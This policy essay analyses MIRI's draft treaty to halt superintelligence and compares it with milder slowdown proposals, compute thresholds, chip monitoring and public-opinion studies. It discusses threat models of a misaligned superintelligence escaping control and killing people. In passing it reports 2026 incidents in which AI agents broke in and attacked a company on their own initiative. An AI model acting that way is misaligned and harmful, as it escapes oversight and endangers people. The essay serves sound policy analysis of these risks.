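If nobody could control a superintelligence, better vaccines and threats of sabotage would be of little use, and the obvious policy would be not to build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for this policy in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Soares now leads. Two months after the book came out, four MIRI researchers published a draft treaty to halt development worldwide.

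### The argument for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques would cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains the draft treaty, ask their readers to accept less. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. Their argument goes roughly like this:

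1. AI companies are trying to build systems that far exceed people at every cognitive task, and they may succeed soon.
2. Present methods don't give developers reliable control over what such a system pursues. Automated training sets billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can edit them to give it a chosen goal.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could permanently disempower people and would plausibly kill them, either deliberately or as a side effect of something else.
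4. The hardest problems would appear only in systems too powerful to stop, so the first serious failure could be final.
5. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so developers have to stop well before that point.
6. A superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so every country has to stop.

The case for a halt differs from the case for ordinary regulation because it depends on the claim that the first failure could be final. Aircraft became safe partly because engineers investigated crashes. If AI developers could learn from disasters the same way, their poor control over today's models would be a reason for testing and licensing rather than a halt.

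The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Such a system could kill everyone by definition, so the useful question is whether anyone could build one.

Critics reject different steps in the argument. Horowitz and Kahn call superintelligence an unproven concept. Eric Xing doubts that intelligence alone would let an AI design a plague. Mazarr expects gradual progress rather than one decisive failure. According to the Breakthrough Journal essay, this summer's break-ins did not reveal misalignment.

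Dario Amodei of Anthropic mainly disputes the claim about control. In a January 2026 essay, he objects to what he calls a hidden assumption that an AI would single-mindedly pursue one coherent, narrow goal. Defenders of the argument reply that they concluded this rather than assumed it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Amodei also dislikes the quasi-religious language of AI "doomerism", but thinks the world is "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares more about how certain the catastrophe is than about whether it could happen.

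The break-ins provide evidence for both sides. They support the claim that developers can't reliably control what their models pursue. But they were serious failures that killed nobody, and the companies changed their practices afterwards, which is the kind of learning that supporters of the halt say won't be possible. A supporter can answer that these agents were too weak to survive being switched off, so fixing them teaches us little about systems that could. The argument seems to depend more on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to much stronger ones than on any particular probability of extinction.

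### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft would prohibit anyone from using more than 10^24 operations to train a model. This limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and those thresholds only trigger extra duties. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Developers could keep running these models but couldn't retrain them with more than 10^23 operations.

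Anyone could train a model freely using fewer than 10^22 operations. Between that threshold and a higher limit, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and use only approved techniques. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and give written approval before training began.

Governments would enforce the limits mainly through chips. Within 120 days, they would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and house it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. At full capacity, it would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. If they couldn't tell what a facility's chips were doing, the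 owner would have to switch the chips off.

The most unusual part restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without notifying inspectors.

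Officials would monitor research by interviewing scientists and tracking where they work. The small number of researchers makes this more feasible, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000. It would still require extensive surveillance of people who have done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues also suggest in a footnote that governments explore treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

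An Executive Council would run the agreement, initially with the United States and China as its only members. Because it would act by consensus, either country could apparently veto a surprise inspection of its own facilities. The draft partly compensates for this by protecting whistleblowers, offering them asylum, and having each government gather its own intelligence. Even so, a treaty premised on distrust should not let the countries most likely to be suspected of violations block inspections.

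The agreement would last indefinitely, potentially for decades. One suggested condition for lifting it is that alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the relevant problems. This condition is hard to reconcile with the argument, made by supporters of a halt, that the hardest problems appear only in systems the treaty forbids. Counting success with weaker systems would lend support to critics who expect developers to learn gradually, but if that success doesn't count, it is hard to see what would ever end the halt. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, and its supporters imagine a closely monitored global project at the end. These measures could reduce the problem but wouldn't eliminate it.

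The draft may also soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues thought it would be enough if governments adopted it in 2025, but they warned that limits on training won't be enough once AI can do much of the work of AI research. Inspectors would then have to check what existing models are used for, which is much harder. Anthropic has since told investors that it may soon reach its own threshold for automated research.

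MIRI does not expect governments to sign the whole agreement at once, so it suggests that the United States and China begin with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials, tell each other about major training runs, and test inspection methods together before agreeing on limits.

### What a weapons-based policy would allow

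Under the CBRN framing, a company can train a dangerous model as long as it secures the weights and vets its customers. The draft treaty would forbid training the model at all, because those precautions don't help if the danger comes from the model itself.

| Activity | Typical weapons-based policy | MIRI's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A trusted company trains a much larger model under guard | Allowed with safeguards | Prohibited above 10^24 operations, barring a special exception |
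| A university publishes a far cheaper way to train general models | Usually allowed | Controlled or prohibited |
| A company designs a more efficient AI chip | Allowed, perhaps with export controls | Controlled or prohibited |
| People keep using an open-weight model that is good at virology | A central worry | Allowed, but not large-scale retraining |
| A hospital runs an existing model | Allowed | Allowed, on monitored chips if its cluster is large |

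The treaty is therefore much stricter about future models than a weapons-based policy, but looser about some existing ones. Scher and colleagues say that a halt would also be effective against misuse. This is true only of the extra help that later models would give an attacker, because people could go on using today's models. A government worried about both dangers would still need DNA screening and filters.

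Measures well short of a halt could also satisfy many people in the CBRN camp. If the concern is that a model could give expert help with viruses, a developer can leave hazardous biology out of the training data and keep improving the model in other areas. Under the existential-risk framing, this would leave most of the danger in place, because the model would still get better at planning, hacking and persuasion.

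### Milder proposals

The best-known call for a ban is a statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories. They want a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. The statement is milder than MIRI's draft mainly because it doesn't say how anyone would enforce the ban. Requiring public support widens its appeal, since people who expect the technology to be safe could still sign because they object to a few companies deciding for everyone.

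*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), co-written by a member of the campaign group PauseAI, describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily stop training above a certain scale. The pause would be enforced through registers of chips, export controls and eventually chips that block training above the limit. Officials would lower the limit whenever a model matched earlier performance with less computation. The paper uses both the weapons and existential framings, listing help with biological and chemical weapons and permanent loss of control among the risks.

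On 28 July 2026, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

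The letter asks for a way to slow AI development, but not for anyone to use it yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it doesn't call for a stop or a pause, and Fortune (2026) finds its language careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz, who endorses the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks it mostly shows how frightened people inside the companies are. The fear behind the letter, that automated research will let AI improve AI faster than people can keep up, belongs to the loss-of-control chain.

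Amodei had already complained about the speed of governments in June, when his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, then coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for others. Like the letter, the essay raises concern about AI that improves itself, but unlike MIRI's draft, it would let trusted companies keep training frontier models.

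| Proposal | What it asks for | Main framing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's draft | A halt, possibly for decades | Existential risk |
| October 2025 statement | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Existential risk, plus public consent |
| Compute Pause Button | A temporary limit on training | Both |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Tools for a later slowdown | Loss of control through automated research |
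| Amodei's September essay | Outside evaluators, then coordination | Loss of control through automated research |

### Would rivals carry on?

The usual objection to slowing down is that others will continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports growing agreement among AI's leaders that progress may soon need to slow, but says that no company can risk stopping alone. Supporters of a halt agree that others would continue. Scher and colleagues argue for a treaty because they think an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

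But the race to build superintelligence may not be a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that everyone stopped. If superintelligence would kill its makers too, nobody gains by winning the race, and each side should be glad to stop if it can see that the other has.

Suppose a government could cheat on a treaty without being caught, and it thinks a superintelligence would escape control with probability *q*. Let *W* be the value to the government of winning, and *L* the harm to it of losing control. It can expect to gain from cheating if (1 − *q*) × *W* is greater than *q* × *L*. If *L* is ten times *W*, this holds whenever *q* is below about 9%. A leader who accepts the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% would cheat, but one who believes 10% would not. A treaty therefore needs members who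 believe in the danger as well as inspectors, and at the moment neither government seems to believe in it enough.

A slowdown checked by auditors inside the companies may be the most realistic option for governments that are only half convinced. The MIRI draft would place auditors from the United States and China inside high-risk organisations. They could notice things that counting chips would not reveal, such as a message board full of AI agents planning an attack, or a sudden improvement in training methods. Each government would also get warnings from its own people, which it would be more likely to trust than reports from an international body.

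American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese officials as inspectors, because the officials might learn how to copy their models. The precedents are also weaker than they look. American nuclear plants have resident inspectors, but these work for the American government. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, foreign inspectors could monitor the perimeter of former missile factories and weigh the trucks coming out, but they couldn't go inside. The companies would find it easier to accept the independent evaluators Amodei proposed, but Beijing would have less reason to believe them.

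A slowdown is also harder to verify than a halt. Any very large training run violates a halt unless it has an exemption, but under a slowdown an auditor has to decide whether a particular run is too fast, and the company has an incentive to argue that it isn't.

### War, lost benefits and weak evidence

If sanctions and diplomacy fail, the draft treaty lets governments sabotage a superintelligence project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even in a country that never signed. Members promise not to treat such attacks as aggression, but that promise doesn't bind a country outside the treaty, which may have nuclear weapons.

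Abecassis, one of the drafters, presents the arrangement as a defensive military coalition like those former enemies have formed against a common threat. The drafters also argue that frightened governments would attack anyway, so it is better to have rules that make force a last resort, require a public explanation and forbid annexing territory. These rules make the draft safer than the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Still, the Council reviews an attack only after it has begun, and the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. The risk of war looks reckless to someone who puts the chance of extinction without the arrangement at 0.1%, and quite reasonable to someone who puts it at 50%.

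The benefits lost to a halt are easier to estimate, at least crudely. About 60 million people die each year. If better general-purpose AI would have prevented 1% of those deaths, a 20-year halt would result in 12 million deaths that AI would have prevented. A 10% chance of AI killing all 8.2 billion people alive amounts to 820 million expected deaths. On these assumptions, a halt that removed the whole risk would save lives overall if the risk exceeded about 0.15%. If AI would have prevented 10% of deaths, the break-even point would be about 1.5%. The draft would reduce this loss by permitting narrow AI for medicine and continued use of existing models, but it would still forgo any discoveries that require a better general model.

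The calculation favors the halt by assuming that the treaty works and ignoring the danger of giving governments so much control over computing and research. Scher and colleagues reply that an aligned superintelligence could concentrate power in perhaps one to ten people, which would be worse. This is a fair reply to critics who think a company could control a superintelligence, but it is weaker for anyone who accepts MIRI's main argument that nobody would end up in control.

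Some critics object that the premises are speculative. MIRI's researchers reply that the limit on training compute should be low because nobody knows which training run will be dangerous. Uncertainty is a good reason for some safety margin, but it doesn't determine how large the margin should be. The researchers describe their thresholds as best guesses, and the same reasoning could justify a limit of 10^23 or 10^22 FLOP. The early stages of the proposal are easier to defend, since tracking chips and notifying rivals of large training runs would be useful even if superintelligence were decades away.

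### How the public responds

A halt would need a great deal of political support, and talk of extinction may be a poor way to win it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025. Respondents saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

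Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, contrary to the abstract's claim that they did worst in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. These explanations may be right, but the test didn't check them. It measured only which messages people preferred, and a message that came last could still persuade. It also included only three sentences about extinction, and one unpopular sentence can lower a whole theme's result, as a sentence about a chatbot therapist did for mental health. An independent repeat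 would be useful because the lead researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, whose earlier research favoured everyday concerns.

Although the message draws little enthusiasm, Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls in which about 60% of respondents were concerned about losing control of AI. But people rank AI well below war, unemployment and climate change, so politicians can ignore the concern with little political risk.

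Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as biased algorithms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, some people read headlines about catastrophic risks, while others read about immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments are good evidence about ordinary readers but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time and may have to choose which bill to debate.

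Both studies predate the summer of 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues think that the 1983 television film *The Day After* changed minds about nuclear war partly because many viewers remembered bombed cities. Until July, nobody had a comparable memory of AI agents attacking a company on their own initiative. If the lack of a real example made the message about existential risk less persuasive, that message should be more persuasive in a repeat of the test now.
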